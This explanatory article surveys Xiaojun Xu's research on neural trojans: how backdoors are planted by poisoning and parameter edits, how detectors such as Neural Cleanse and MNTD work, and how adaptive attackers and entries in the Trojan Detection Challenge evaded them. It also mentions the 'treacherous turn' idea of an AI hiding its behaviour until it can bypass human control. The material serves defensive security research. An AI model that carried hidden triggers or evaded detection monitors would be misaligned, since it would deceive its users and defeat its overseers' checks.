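# Xiaojun Xu's research on detecting neural trojans and backdoors

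## Early work and the problem of hidden backdoors, 2017 to 2019

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when an input contains a pattern called the trigger, which can be as small as a patch of pixels in the corner of an image. The attacker keeps the trigger secret, so a user who tests the model on ordinary data has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

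Xiaojun Xu has worked on finding trojans since 2019. Before that, Xu published with Dawn Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, while also affiliated with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Papers from that time include one on attacks against image-understanding systems and one on a machine-learning filter for malicious phone calls. Xu then took a PhD at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, with Carl Gunter and Bo Li as joint advisers. Xu's dissertation, *Enhancing the robustness of machine learning models* (June 2023), covers trojans, tampering with graph data, and model designs with guaranteed robustness. Its defence against trojans is a classifier that takes other neural networks as inputs, which is the idea behind Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD).

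After the PhD, Xu joined ByteDance Research. A version of *Reasoned Safety Alignment* by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) dated 6 March 2026 lists Xu at ByteDance Seed, the company's AI model group. Xu was still publishing with Bo Li in October 2025, on *Any-Depth Alignment* by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025). Several researchers share Xu's name, and the *Xiaojun Xu* page on dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, lists work on bamboo forests, Parkinson's disease and unmanned vehicles beside the papers on trojans. Readers can tell the researchers apart only by their co-authors and affiliations, and can only infer Xu's own views on AI risk from co-authored papers.

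### Adversarial examples against vision-and-language models

*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model gets them wrong, even though nobody has tampered with the model itself. The paper appeared at CVPR 2018, a computer-vision conference. Researchers could already fool plain image classifiers this way. Object detectors, which first find an object in the picture and then name it, looked harder to fool because another group had reported that adversarial images made for classifiers failed against them. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether this kind of localisation, or a language component, was a real defence.

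They chose three systems. DenseCap picks out regions of an image and writes a caption for each. MCB and N2NMN answer written questions about an image, and both compute an attention map, which weights parts of the image by their relevance to the question. MCB runs every question through the same network, while N2NMN assembles a different layout for each question, which might have made it harder to attack.

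The attacker in these experiments has white-box access, meaning it can see the model's internal parameters. Given an image x and a target answer t, the attacker must find an altered image x′ such that f(x′) = t and d(x′, x) ≤ B, where f is the model, d measures the distance between the two images and B is the largest change allowed. For the question-answering models, the attack adds random noise to the image and then refines the result by gradient descent. It minimises the sum of a term that falls as the target answer becomes more probable, a term that falls as the model's current wrong guess becomes less probable, and a penalty that applies only when the distance comes close to B. Until the penalty applies, making the change smaller does not in itself reduce this sum, so the attack can use the allowed change to make the target answer more probable.

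For DenseCap, Xu and colleagues kept the correct regions, replaced every caption with a single target caption, and adjusted the image until the model's output matched those regions and that caption. With five target captions and 1,000 images, the attack failed on 17 of 5,000 image-caption pairs, which they report as a 99.65% success rate. With 1,000 captions and five images, the rate was 97.24%. These rates used a loose criterion, which counted an attack as a success if any of the five most confident captions roughly resembled the target on an automatic measure of similar wording. On a stricter test, where the top caption had to match the target word for word, the attack still succeeded on more than half of the images for three of the five target captions.

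The two question-answering models were no more resistant to the attack. It succeeded on both models in all 100 hand-picked cases, each with a wrong but plausible target answer, and in about 94% to 96% of 30,000 combinations of image, question and answer. N2NMN's changing layout lowered the model's confidence in the wrong answers but did not prevent them. An older attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had success rates within a percentage point of these, so the weakness did not depend on the new algorithm.

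In DenseCap, the boxes stayed roughly where they belonged. In one photograph, the model still located the plates but captioned all of them "a window on a building". Correct localisation did not prevent the error, which arose in the later captioning step. In the question-answering models, the attention maps moved. Both models focused on a stop sign in one clean image, but on a street sign in the altered version, and the answer changed to a one-way sign. Attention and localisation are differentiable parts of the same network, so an attacker with white-box access can compute how each pixel affects them and steer them along with the rest of the network. The experiments used only digital files, so they do not show whether a printed image in front of a camera would have worked as well.

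Language was the main obstacle to the attacks, and the choice of image mattered little by comparison. When the target answer was the wrong type for the question, such as a number in reply to a question about colour, success fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. No attack the group tried could get MCB to answer "partly" when asked which animal was next to a man. In a test with ten question-and-answer pairs, nine worked on all 5,000 images and the tenth worked on none.

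### How a trojan differs, and how attackers plant one

A trojan requires an attacker to tamper with the model beforehand, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness already present in a clean model. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) compare adversarial examples to bugs in an honest model and call their own attack a backdoor. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues add that an attacker has to craft an adversarial change for one particular image, while a single trigger works on any input. This distinction is less firm than the one based on tampering, because researchers had already found "universal" perturbations, single patterns that fool a clean model on many images.

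Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out data. Acting as the dishonest trainer, they built a network to detect US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and added to its training data copies of stop signs with a yellow square on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

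One version of the backdoored network, whose trigger was a small picture of a bomb, classified only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, down from 88.3%. A customer who checked the results class by class might have noticed the drop, but it could have had many causes and would not have indicated what the trigger was. Retraining also does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a trojaned network on Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. That gap was 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for a network without a backdoor.

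Adding mislabelled examples to the training data in this way is called poisoning. The trigger may replace some of the pixels, as the sticker does, or lie faintly over the whole image. Direct parameter manipulation does not require the training data. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the attacker takes a finished model, computes a trigger that suits it, reconstructs some inputs from the model, and retrains the model on those inputs with the trigger added. The paper also describes a latent attack, in which the trojan stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model for a task the attacker anticipated.

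Trojans also differ in what the trigger does. In a single-target attack, every input with the trigger gets the same wrong answer, the target label. The stop-sign trojan is close to this, with "speed limit" as the target. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each class to the next one, so a handwritten 1 is classified as a 2 and a 9 as a 0. Gu and colleagues built a digit classifier of this kind that gave the attacker's intended wrong answer on more than 99% of digits with the trigger. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of the network without the trojan.

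### What the detectors of 2019 assumed

A defender can look for a trojan at three levels. Dataset-level detection searches the training data for poisoned examples, so it fails if the attacker changed the model's parameters directly. Input-level detection checks each input, so it must run every time the model is used. Model-level detection checks the finished model itself. Xu and colleagues preferred this approach because a user has to run the check only once.

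By 2019 there were methods for checking training data, inputs and models. Activation Clustering sorts the training examples of a class into two groups by the model's internal features, in the hope that the poisoned ones end up together, and Spectral Signatures scores training examples by how far they stand out. STRIP overlays other clean images on an input and treats a prediction that stays confident as a sign of a trigger. SentiNet finds the most influential part of an image and pastes it onto other images to check whether their labels change. Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect examine the model itself. The table shows what each method needs and misses, according to Xu and colleagues; black-box access means the defender can see only the model's outputs.

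| Detector | Level | What the defender needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Model | White-box access, clean data | All-to-all trojans, large triggers, trojans in two-class models |
| DeepInspect | Model | Black-box access | All-to-all trojans, trojans in two-class models |
| Activation Clustering | Dataset | White-box access, the training data | Trojans planted without poisoning |
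| Spectral Signatures | Dataset | The training data | Trojans planted without poisoning |
| STRIP | Input | Black-box access, clean data | All-to-all trojans |
| SentiNet | Input | White-box access, clean data | Large triggers |

These judgements come from researchers proposing a rival detector. However, Wang and colleagues had already found in their own tests that Neural Cleanse had trouble with large triggers, and its gap on all-to-all attacks follows from how the method works.

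Suppose a trojan sends every image with the trigger to label A. Then a change no bigger than the trigger is enough to move an image of any other class into A. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut. Moving all images into a label that the attacker left alone should take a much larger change. So for each label t they search for the smallest patch that turns clean images of every other class into t, a procedure now known as trigger inversion. The patch consists of a mask m, which sets how far to overwrite each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the colours. Over a set of clean images x, the search minimises

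loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the model f outputs t for the patched image. The second is the size of the patch, measured as the sum of all the mask values. λ sets the balance between the two, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

The result is one patch size per label, and the last step tests these sizes for outliers. It measures how far each label's patch size is from the median size, then divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median distance, which makes the scale comparable to a standard deviation. A label is suspect if its patch is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

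On six trojaned models, for digits, traffic signs and faces, the most suspicious label always scored above 3, and no label in the matching clean models reached 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 labels in one face-recognition model that had 1,283 labels. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. It also failed when the attacker had planted separate trojans for more than 8 of the 43 labels, because the small patches were then no longer unusual.

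An all-to-all trojan removes the shortcut. The trigger makes the model classify 1s as 2s, 3s as 4s and 7s as 8s, so it doesn't send all inputs to a single label. To push all digits into class 2, the search needs a patch roughly as large as it would on a clean model. Because the attacker treats every label alike, no label stands out in the last step.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect with AUC, the standard score in this field. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. If three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models. In this example, a defender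 who flagged every model above 0.5 would still miss one trojaned model and wrongly flag one clean one.

Neural Cleanse did little better than chance against all-to-all trojans, with an AUC of 51.46% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 52.34% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Only the MNIST result is good evidence that the all-to-all attack itself caused the failure, because Neural Cleanse had reached 92.43% there on single-target trojans with small patches. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 53.71% on single-target trojans, so something other than the all-to-all attack must also have been a problem.

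Wang and colleagues also propose a slower search for trojans that affect only some classes, which computes a separate patch for every pair of source and target labels. An all-to-all trojan on ten digits would give ten of the ninety pairs unusually small patches, so this version might well expose it, though it would require nine times as many searches. The defender would still have to guess the form of the trojan to pick the right search, and Xu's group tried to remove the need for that guess with MNTD.

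## Meta Neural Trojan Detection, 2019 to 2021

MNTD treats trojan detection as a problem of classifying neural networks. The defender trains many small networks, called shadow models, and plants trojans in half of them. The defender then trains another network, the meta-classifier, to tell the clean shadow models from the trojaned ones, and applies it to the model under inspection, called the target model.

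Xu and colleagues first posted the method in October 2019 and published the final paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. An earlier version gave the defender more data and used some different test settings, so its numbers differ from the final ones. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues had described a very similar detector for image models in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019), four months before the October posting.

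### What the attacker and the defender can do

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the training data, the training process and the model's parameters, and may plant the trojan by any method. The only constraint is that the trojaned model must be about as accurate on ordinary data as a clean one.

The defender has black-box access to the target model and can read the probability it gives to each class. The defender does not know the attack or the model's architecture and cannot see the model's training data, but does have a small set of clean data for the same task. This set may overlap with the attacker's data but is smaller.

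In the main experiments, the shadow models had the same architecture as the target models, which made the defender's task easier. Xu and colleagues tested unknown architectures separately.

### Shadow models and jumbo learning

When Xu and colleagues planted the attacker's own trojan in the shadow models, the detection AUC was between 99.61% and 100% in every experiment of the earlier version. A real defender does not know which trojan the attacker used, so the group tried two ways of training without that knowledge.

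One-class learning uses only clean shadow models. Training pushes the meta-classifier's scores for these models above a threshold while raising the threshold as far as possible, and any target model that scores below it is suspect. This method can miss trojans because clean and trojaned models differ very little when the trigger is absent, and a meta-classifier trained without trojaned models is unlikely to learn those differences.

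Jumbo learning adds trojaned shadow models with many different trojans. Attackers can plant trojans in many ways, but Xu and colleagues argue that they all activate them in the same way, by adding a pattern to the input. Two models that give the same wrong answers to the same trigger are then roughly equivalent, however the attackers made them. The defender can therefore use the simplest method, poisoning the training data, and vary only the trigger and the wrong answer. The formula for adding a trigger to an input x is

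x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

Here x′ is the altered input and t is the trigger pattern. The mask m is 1 where the trigger applies and 0 elsewhere, so it sets the trigger's shape and position. The transparency α sets how much of the original shows through. If a pixel inside the mask has value 0.2 and the trigger value there is 1.0, then α = 0 changes the pixel to 1.0, covering the original as an opaque sticker would. With α = 0.9, the new value is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, a change that is hard to see.

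For each trojaned shadow model, the defender drew m, t and α at random, along with a target label and the share of training examples to poison. On images, the trigger was either a square of 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels at a random position or a faint pattern over the whole image. The poisoned share ranged from 5% to 50%. The same formula worked for sound, with m marking a stretch of time. Text can't be blended this way, so the defender inserted one or two random words into a sentence instead.

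### Reading a model through its outputs

A meta-classifier needs a list of numbers as its input, and a neural network is not one. MNTD gets around this by showing every model the same k inputs, called queries, and joining the outputs into one feature vector:

R = [f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₖ)]

Xu and colleagues used ten queries. A model with ten classes returns ten probabilities per query, so its feature vector has 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a small two-layer network, takes this vector and returns a score for how likely the model is to contain a trojan.

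Random queries were unreliable, so the group adopted query tuning from *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017). Oh and colleagues had trained 10,000 digit classifiers with different architectures, training methods and data, and then a "classifier of classifiers" to infer twelve such properties from the models' outputs. With 100 fixed queries, its average accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 34.9% for guessing. Optimising the queries together with the classifier raised accuracy to 80.1%.

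MNTD does the same for trojans. The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them and the meta-classifier's parameters θ together to minimise

Σ L(META(Rᵢ; θ), bᵢ)

The sum runs over all shadow models. Rᵢ is the feature vector of shadow model i, bᵢ indicates whether that model has a trojan, and the loss L is large when the meta-classifier's score disagrees with bᵢ. The queries affect this sum through Rᵢ, so computing gradients for the queries requires the shadow models' parameters, which the defender has from training them. For the target model, the defender needs only its outputs on the finished queries.

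MNTD is a black-box method except on text, such as film reviews, where it needs white-box access to the target model's first layer. Words are discrete, so gradient descent cannot gradually change one word into another. Xu and colleagues instead tuned the vectors that a language model first converts words into, and fed these directly into the target model.

The tuned queries hint at how the method works. When the shadow models contained the attacker's exact trojan, a patch in the bottom-right corner of a digit image, one of the tuned queries developed a similar pattern in the same corner. Jumbo learning produced queries full of small local patterns. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each of their own optimised images comes to contain many possible triggers, so a trojaned network is likely to react to at least one. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

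### Results on five datasets

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), one-second recordings of spoken commands, Irish electricity-meter records and film reviews. The attacker trained on half of each training set. The defender had 2%, or 1,200 digits from MNIST and fewer than 200 film-review sentences. For each task, the defender trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models.

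The triggers suited the type of data. In the speech data, one was a short artificial sound at the end of a recording and another was a faint bell ringing in the background. In the electricity data, the trigger was zero power use between 9 and 10 on weekday mornings, which made the model classify a household as a business. In the film reviews, the word "yes" at the start of a sentence made the model classify a positive review as negative.

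MNTD's average AUC was about 97%, and its lowest was 89.23%, on film reviews. Spectral Signatures scored 95.70% there, but it needs the training data, which the defender in this threat model does not have. MNTD had scored 96.38% on film reviews in the earlier version, where the defender had 10% of the data. The smaller dataset is a likely reason for the drop, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

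Xu and colleagues call some of their comparisons unfair. STRIP and Spectral Signatures do not produce a score for a whole model, so the group averaged each method's scores over the training examples to get one. Only Neural Cleanse had public code when they wrote the earlier version, so they also had to reimplement other methods. Low scores for these methods are therefore weak evidence of how well they do what they were designed to do.

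Comparisons between versions of MNTD are more informative because the same group built them all and tested them on the same models. The table gives AUCs from the earlier version, with the defender holding 10% of the data. "≤50%" means no better than guessing.

| Task and trigger | Clean shadow models only | Jumbo learning, random queries | Jumbo learning, tuned queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small patch | 99.92% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
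| Digits, blended noise | ≤50% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Photographs, small patch | 64.16% | 96.07% | 99.54% |
| Photographs, blended noise | ≤50% | 95.20% | 95.44% |
| Speech, short sound | 71.13% | 88.78% | 93.24% |
| Speech, background bell | 82.76% | 81.18% | 92.77% |
| Electricity, one hour set to zero | 100.00% | 79.26% | 100.00% |
| Electricity, blended noise | 100.00% | 78.49% | 100.00% |
| Film reviews, added word | 66.35% | 62.63% | 96.38% |

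One-class learning, which trains on clean models alone, worked perfectly on electricity records and failed completely on blended triggers in images. Xu and colleagues had no explanation for the difference and left it to future work. The method is hard to rely on because a defender cannot know beforehand which kind of case they face.

Query tuning made little difference on images but added more than 20 points on electricity records and more than 33 on film reviews. Kolouri and colleagues found a larger effect on images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs with more varied classes, their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.61 with random noise images and between 0.86 and 0.94 with optimised ones.

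### Trojans unlike those in the training set

Xu and colleagues describe MNTD as making no assumption about the attack. Jumbo learning does make assumptions, because every trojaned shadow model is trained on poisoned data and has a single target label and a trigger that fits the formula. The claim can only mean that a meta-classifier trained on these trojans also recognises others, and the group ran several tests of this.

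Meta Neural Trojan Detection achieved AUCs of 98.62% to 100% on all-to-all trojans, which Neural Cleanse could not find, and 92.78% to 99.99% on latent trojans and those planted by changing parameters directly. In the earlier version, the group also tried triggers made of separate pieces, such as one altered pixel in each corner of an image. The AUCs were 93.21% to 100%, although all the training triggers had been in one piece. These results support the argument that how an attacker plants a trojan matters less than what the trojan does.

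Trojans were harder to detect in models with unknown architectures. Xu and colleagues tested this on six standard network designs, using photographs of dogs and cats from ImageNet, a large image collection. They trained the meta-classifier on five designs and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each design. The AUCs ranged from 81.25% for ResNet-18 to 89.84% for DenseNet-121. The defender had 10% of the data in this test, five times as much as in the main experiments, but only 64 shadow models per design.

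Each of these AUCs was measured on only 16 clean and 16 trojaned target models, so its standard error is roughly seven percentage points. That is too large to rank the six designs reliably, although all six scores are clearly better than guessing. Xu and colleagues expected more shadow models to raise the scores.

However, a single fixed pattern activates each trojan in these tests, just as in the training set. The formula does not cover triggers that change from image to image, because t is the same for every input. Results from Kolouri and colleagues suggest that even modest differences can matter when the training triggers are uniform. Their detector had an AUC of 0.83 when trained on traffic-sign models with triggers of 7 by 7 pixels and tested on models with triggers of 5 by 5, and 0.80 when the sizes were reversed. Jumbo learning varies the trigger's size during training, so it should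 handle changes in size better.

Later researchers have been more sceptical. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues write in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) that MNTD and similar meta-classifiers do well on known attacks but fail to generalise to new ones. This is weaker evidence than a test, because the claim comes from a survey of earlier work in a paper proposing a rival detector. *TrojanDec* (2025) tested MNTD on self-supervised encoders, which turn images into general-purpose features for other models to use. MNTD's detection accuracy was between 50.51% and 55.67%, close to guessing. However, an encoder has no classes or target label of its own, so it is very different from the models for which Xu and colleagues designed the method.

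### Cost

MNTD needs about 14 hours of preparation per task, nearly all of it spent on training 4,096 shadow models. A digit classifier took 12 seconds to train on a single graphics card. Checking a target model afterwards took 2.6 milliseconds, because the defender only has to run ten queries and one small network.

Xu and colleagues found that other detectors took between 20 and 1,000 seconds per model and had to start again for each one. At those speeds, MNTD's total time, including preparation, becomes shorter than the slowest detector's after about 50 models and the fastest detector's after about 2,500. MNTD therefore suits a company that screens many models for the same task, but almost any other method would be faster for someone checking one downloaded model.

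Training fewer shadow models would require less computation. On CIFAR-10, the group still got good results with 16 clean and 16 trojaned shadow models, and the AUC kept rising as they added more.

### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and designs the trojan to evade it. Xu and colleagues considered a strong adaptive attacker, who has the exact queries and the meta-classifier's parameters. This attacker's trojaned models evaded plain MNTD more than 99% of the time, with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean inputs and almost no effect on how reliably the trigger worked. Kolouri and colleagues also found that an attacker with full access could bypass their own detector, though they considered such access often impractical.

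Xu and colleagues' proposed defence, MNTD-robust, depends on a secret that the defender creates after the attacker has finished. The defender gives the meta-classifier random parameters and keeps them fixed, training only the queries until the meta-classifier separates the clean shadow models from the trojaned ones. Different random parameters lead to different queries, so an attacker who prepared for one version of the detector faces a different one. The defender can reuse the shadow models, which take the most computation, and can check a whole batch of models with one random meta-classifier as long as the attacker finished them all before the defender generated it.

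Against adaptive attackers, MNTD-robust had AUCs between 75.60% and 97.27%. At the low end, it would score a random clean model as more suspicious than a random trojaned one about a quarter of the time, so a defender would have to accept many missed trojans or many false alarms. In their conference poster, Xu and colleagues claim only "some robustness" for this version.

In the earlier version of the paper, MNTD-robust did worse against adaptive attackers who planted the trojan by changing parameters directly, scoring 69.60% on digits and 58.91% on photographs. The group hypothesized that because this attack retrains only a small part of the model, the tuned queries are similar even when the random parameters differ, so the attacker can predict them well enough. Randomness also weakened detection when nobody was trying to evade it. On photographs with blended triggers, the AUC fell from 95.44%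 for plain MNTD to 84.39% for MNTD-robust.

### Limits of the method

Most of the models in these experiments were small. The digit classifier had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and the CIFAR-10 classifier had four. In the earlier version, clean target models on CIFAR-10 classified only about 61% of images correctly, partly because they were simple and trained on half the data. The ImageNet models were larger and took about ten minutes each to train. At that rate, training all 4,096 shadow models would take about four weeks on one machine.

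A meta-classifier also works for only one task. Its queries must match the target model's input format, and the length of the feature vector depends on the number of classes. A defender who has screened digit classifiers needs new shadow models and new queries to screen traffic sign classifiers.

MNTD also needs the probability of every class, and Xu and colleagues did not design it for services that return only the most likely label. In Oh and colleagues' own setting, with fixed queries, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 39.5% when they could see only the top label, not far above the 34.9% for guessing.

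Finally, the defender needs clean, labelled data for the target model's task. Two per cent of a training set is a small amount, but it must come from a source the attacker could not tamper with, because a trojan in that data would also end up in the supposedly clean shadow models. A user who downloads a model because they have no data of their own cannot train shadow models.

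## The Trojan Detection Challenge and later tests, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Xu helped to organise the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which MNTD was one of the detectors to beat. It ran from July to November as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and offered $50,000 in prizes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, sponsored it. The organisers asked on the competition's website, "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" MNTD and other detectors had scored well against standard trojans, but few researchers had tested them on trojans built to avoid detection. The organisers also saw trojans as the closest existing analogue to a "treacherous turn", in which a future AI system behaves well until it has enough power to bypass human control.

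Xu is listed fourth among the 19 authors on the competition's report, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* by Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023). The list includes both organisers and contestants because the organisers invited winning teams to co-author the report, according to the competition's *FAQ*. The NeurIPS page for *The Trojan Detection Challenge* lists Xu as one of eleven organisers, and the rules barred organisers from competing. Mazeika and colleagues do not say which organiser did what, so Xu's share of the work is unknown.

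### The five tracks

The organisers trained 8,000 networks for contestants to examine. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), or German traffic signs (GTSRB). Most were larger and more modern than those Xu's group had used in 2021. The sign classifiers, for example, were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

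Each trigger was either a small patch or a faint pattern over the whole image, and each trojan had a single target label. The organisers modified both kinds of attack to make them harder to detect. They included no all-to-all trojans, which MNTD had detected much better than Neural Cleanse.

In the detection track, contestants received 1,000 networks labelled as clean or trojaned and had to classify 1,000 unlabelled ones. Two other tracks used only trojaned networks, and contestants had to identify the target label in one and the position and shape of the trigger patch in the other. In the evasion track, contestants submitted 200 trojaned digit classifiers designed to evade the organisers' detectors. A submission qualified only if its triggers worked at least 97% of the time on average. The final round tested the detectors on 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of which had trojans planted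 by a method from the evasion track.

The competition attracted 193 teams, of which 70 made a total of 1,210 submissions.

### Results against MNTD

The winners beat MNTD by a wide margin in every track that had a baseline detector. The table also shows Neural Cleanse and ABS, both of which search for triggers.

| Track | Measure | Best entry | MNTD | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
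| Detection | AUC | 99.98% | 63.4% | 73.7% | 62.9% |
| Target label | Accuracy | 98.6% | 28.6% | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Trigger location | Overlap | 28.4% | 5.5% | 6.6% | not tested |
| Final round | AUC | 100% | 49.8% | 60.3% | 49.0% |

Overlap is the area that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the total area they cover. Two equal squares score 33% if one is shifted sideways by half its width, so even the best entry located triggers only roughly.

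MNTD's scores on target labels and trigger location mean little, because Xu and colleagues had designed it only to detect whether a model has a trojan. The organisers had to change its last layer to make it predict labels and locations. Its 63.4% in the detection track is more informative. A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain this low score, because three of the organisers (Xu, Huichen Li and Bo Li) had co-written the MNTD paper. The implementations of the other two detectors are more doubtful. The organisers wrote their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS, and by late October 2022 they had not yet asked the original researchers to check either one, according to a forum post by mmazeika (2022), in *Primary Round Concluded*.

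Entries in the evasion track were scored on the highest AUC that any of three detectors achieved, with lower scores being better. Di Tang's winning entry scored 49.3%, compared with 94.1% for standard trojans and 73.9% for the organisers' own evasive ones.

The organisers acknowledged a flaw in the scoring. The competition rewarded contestants for pushing the AUC of two detectors, which had fixed scoring rules, below 50%, even though a defender can turn an AUC of 20% into 80% by reversing the detector's scores. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning trojans were still harder to detect than their own after allowing for this.

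The third detector, MNTD, did no better than chance. In the 2021 experiments, the attacker had evaded a fixed copy of MNTD. Here, the organisers trained a new copy on a contestant's submitted trojans, and it still could not recognise others from the same contestant. It had only 160 trojaned networks to learn from at a time, but Xu and colleagues had once got good results with 16, so a shortage of examples probably does not fully explain the failure. Mazeika and colleagues believed that nobody had completely fooled MNTD under these conditions before. In 2024, Xu co-authored a paper on attackers who adapt their trojans to detectors that use a model's outputs.

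For the final round, the organisers made the trojaned networks with the method of the second-placed team, NJUST. MNTD did no better than chance at telling these from clean networks, but two contestants' detectors separated them perfectly.

### Why the winning detectors did better

MNTD's meta-classifier uses only a network's responses to a few queries, so it has little evidence of a trojan if those responses are almost exactly what a clean network would give. But planting the trojan also changes the network's parameters, and many of the winners examined those.

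The Exness team, which won the detection track, reduced each network's hundreds of thousands of parameters to one short list of summary statistics, computed layer by layer, and trained simple models on these lists. This worked well on the digit and photograph classifiers. In the final round, the IUB team reached 100% with a deep network that took the parameters directly as input. Both detectors are meta-classifiers, like MNTD, but they use a model's parameters instead of its outputs on queries.

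Other teams relied on trigger inversion. The PurdueRutgers team combined K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, two methods newer than Neural Cleanse, to find target labels and trigger positions. HRI and Exness used trigger inversion for part of their entries. Most winners used different methods for different datasets, so the competition did not produce one detector that worked on all of them.

Later work confirmed that the parameters contained a strong signal of trojans. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how well each parameter alone distinguished clean from trojaned networks. They kept the best 1,000 and fitted a logistic regression, which classifies a network using a weighted sum of those parameters.

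On the challenge's networks, this did not work well until they sorted the parameters by size. A network's hidden units can appear in any order without changing what it computes, so parameters in the same position in two networks may have unrelated roles. Sorting removes the effect of order, so the lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) become identical. Sorting raised the AUC from 54% to 87% on digits, from 71% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 44% to 90% on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, the AUC was 100% with or without sorting.

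It is less clear what the signal is. Huster and colleagues tested whether trojaned networks have larger parameters, which might be expected because these networks must react strongly to a small trigger. They used image classifiers from TrojAI, a US government programme that ran a long series of similar contests. The average size of the parameters did not help distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones. A more flexible model that looked at the size of each layer's parameters separately classified 64% of networks correctly, so the sizes contained some information, but no simple rule explained it.

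### What the contestants had to work with

Contestants in the detection track had 250 labelled networks for each dataset, half of them with trojans from the same attack as in the test. Someone who downloads a single suspicious model has no such examples. MNTD addresses this problem with jumbo learning, in which defenders train their own trojaned networks, but the competition banned training extra networks because it would have favoured teams with more computing power.

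The MNTD baseline did not use jumbo learning either. In a post on the competition's forum, *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*, the contestant ildefons (2022) asked why the published code scored lower than the baseline on the leaderboard. Mantas Mazeika replied that the organisers had run the same code but trained it on all of the supplied networks, while the published version set aside 20% for validation. The challenge therefore tested MNTD's tuned queries and meta-classifier using supplied networks, and its results do not show how well jumbo learning would have performed.

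This makes the score of 63.4% more worrying for query-based detection. Xu and colleagues got near-perfect scores when the shadow models contained the attacker's own trojan, and the baseline was also trained on the attack it had to detect. The baseline had far fewer examples (125 trojaned networks per dataset, compared with 2,048 in the main 2021 experiments), the triggers varied, and many of the networks were larger. Even so, the lower score suggests that the organisers' changes to the attack removed much of the evidence from the networks' outputs.

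The final round was a harder test for the winning detectors because it had no training data. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, contestants had to reuse their existing detectors unchanged. The triggers and target labels were of the same kind as before, but the trojans were planted by a new method. In the forum post *Final Round Dataset*, mmazeika (2022) explained that this would show how detectors performed when the attack changed. The perfect scores are good evidence that the best detectors did not depend on one way of planting trojans.

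This evidence covers only digit classifiers. Contestants also had another advantage, because the rules let them compare the unlabelled networks with one another, for example by clustering them. The final round had 500 clean and 500 trojaned networks, so comparing them could reveal two groups even if no single network looked suspicious. Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether the winners did this.

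Huster and colleagues tested larger changes of attack by training their detector on one type of trigger and testing it on another. On small images of clothing, its AUCs were still between 83% and 100%. But in TrojAI's round 13, where both the triggers and the networks differed between training and test, its AUC was 52%. The only entry above 80% in that round used a form of trigger inversion, which does not need examples of similar trojans.

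Detectors that analyze a model's parameters also require white-box access, so a customer who uses the model through an online service would have to use a method such as MNTD instead.

### Trojans that nobody can detect

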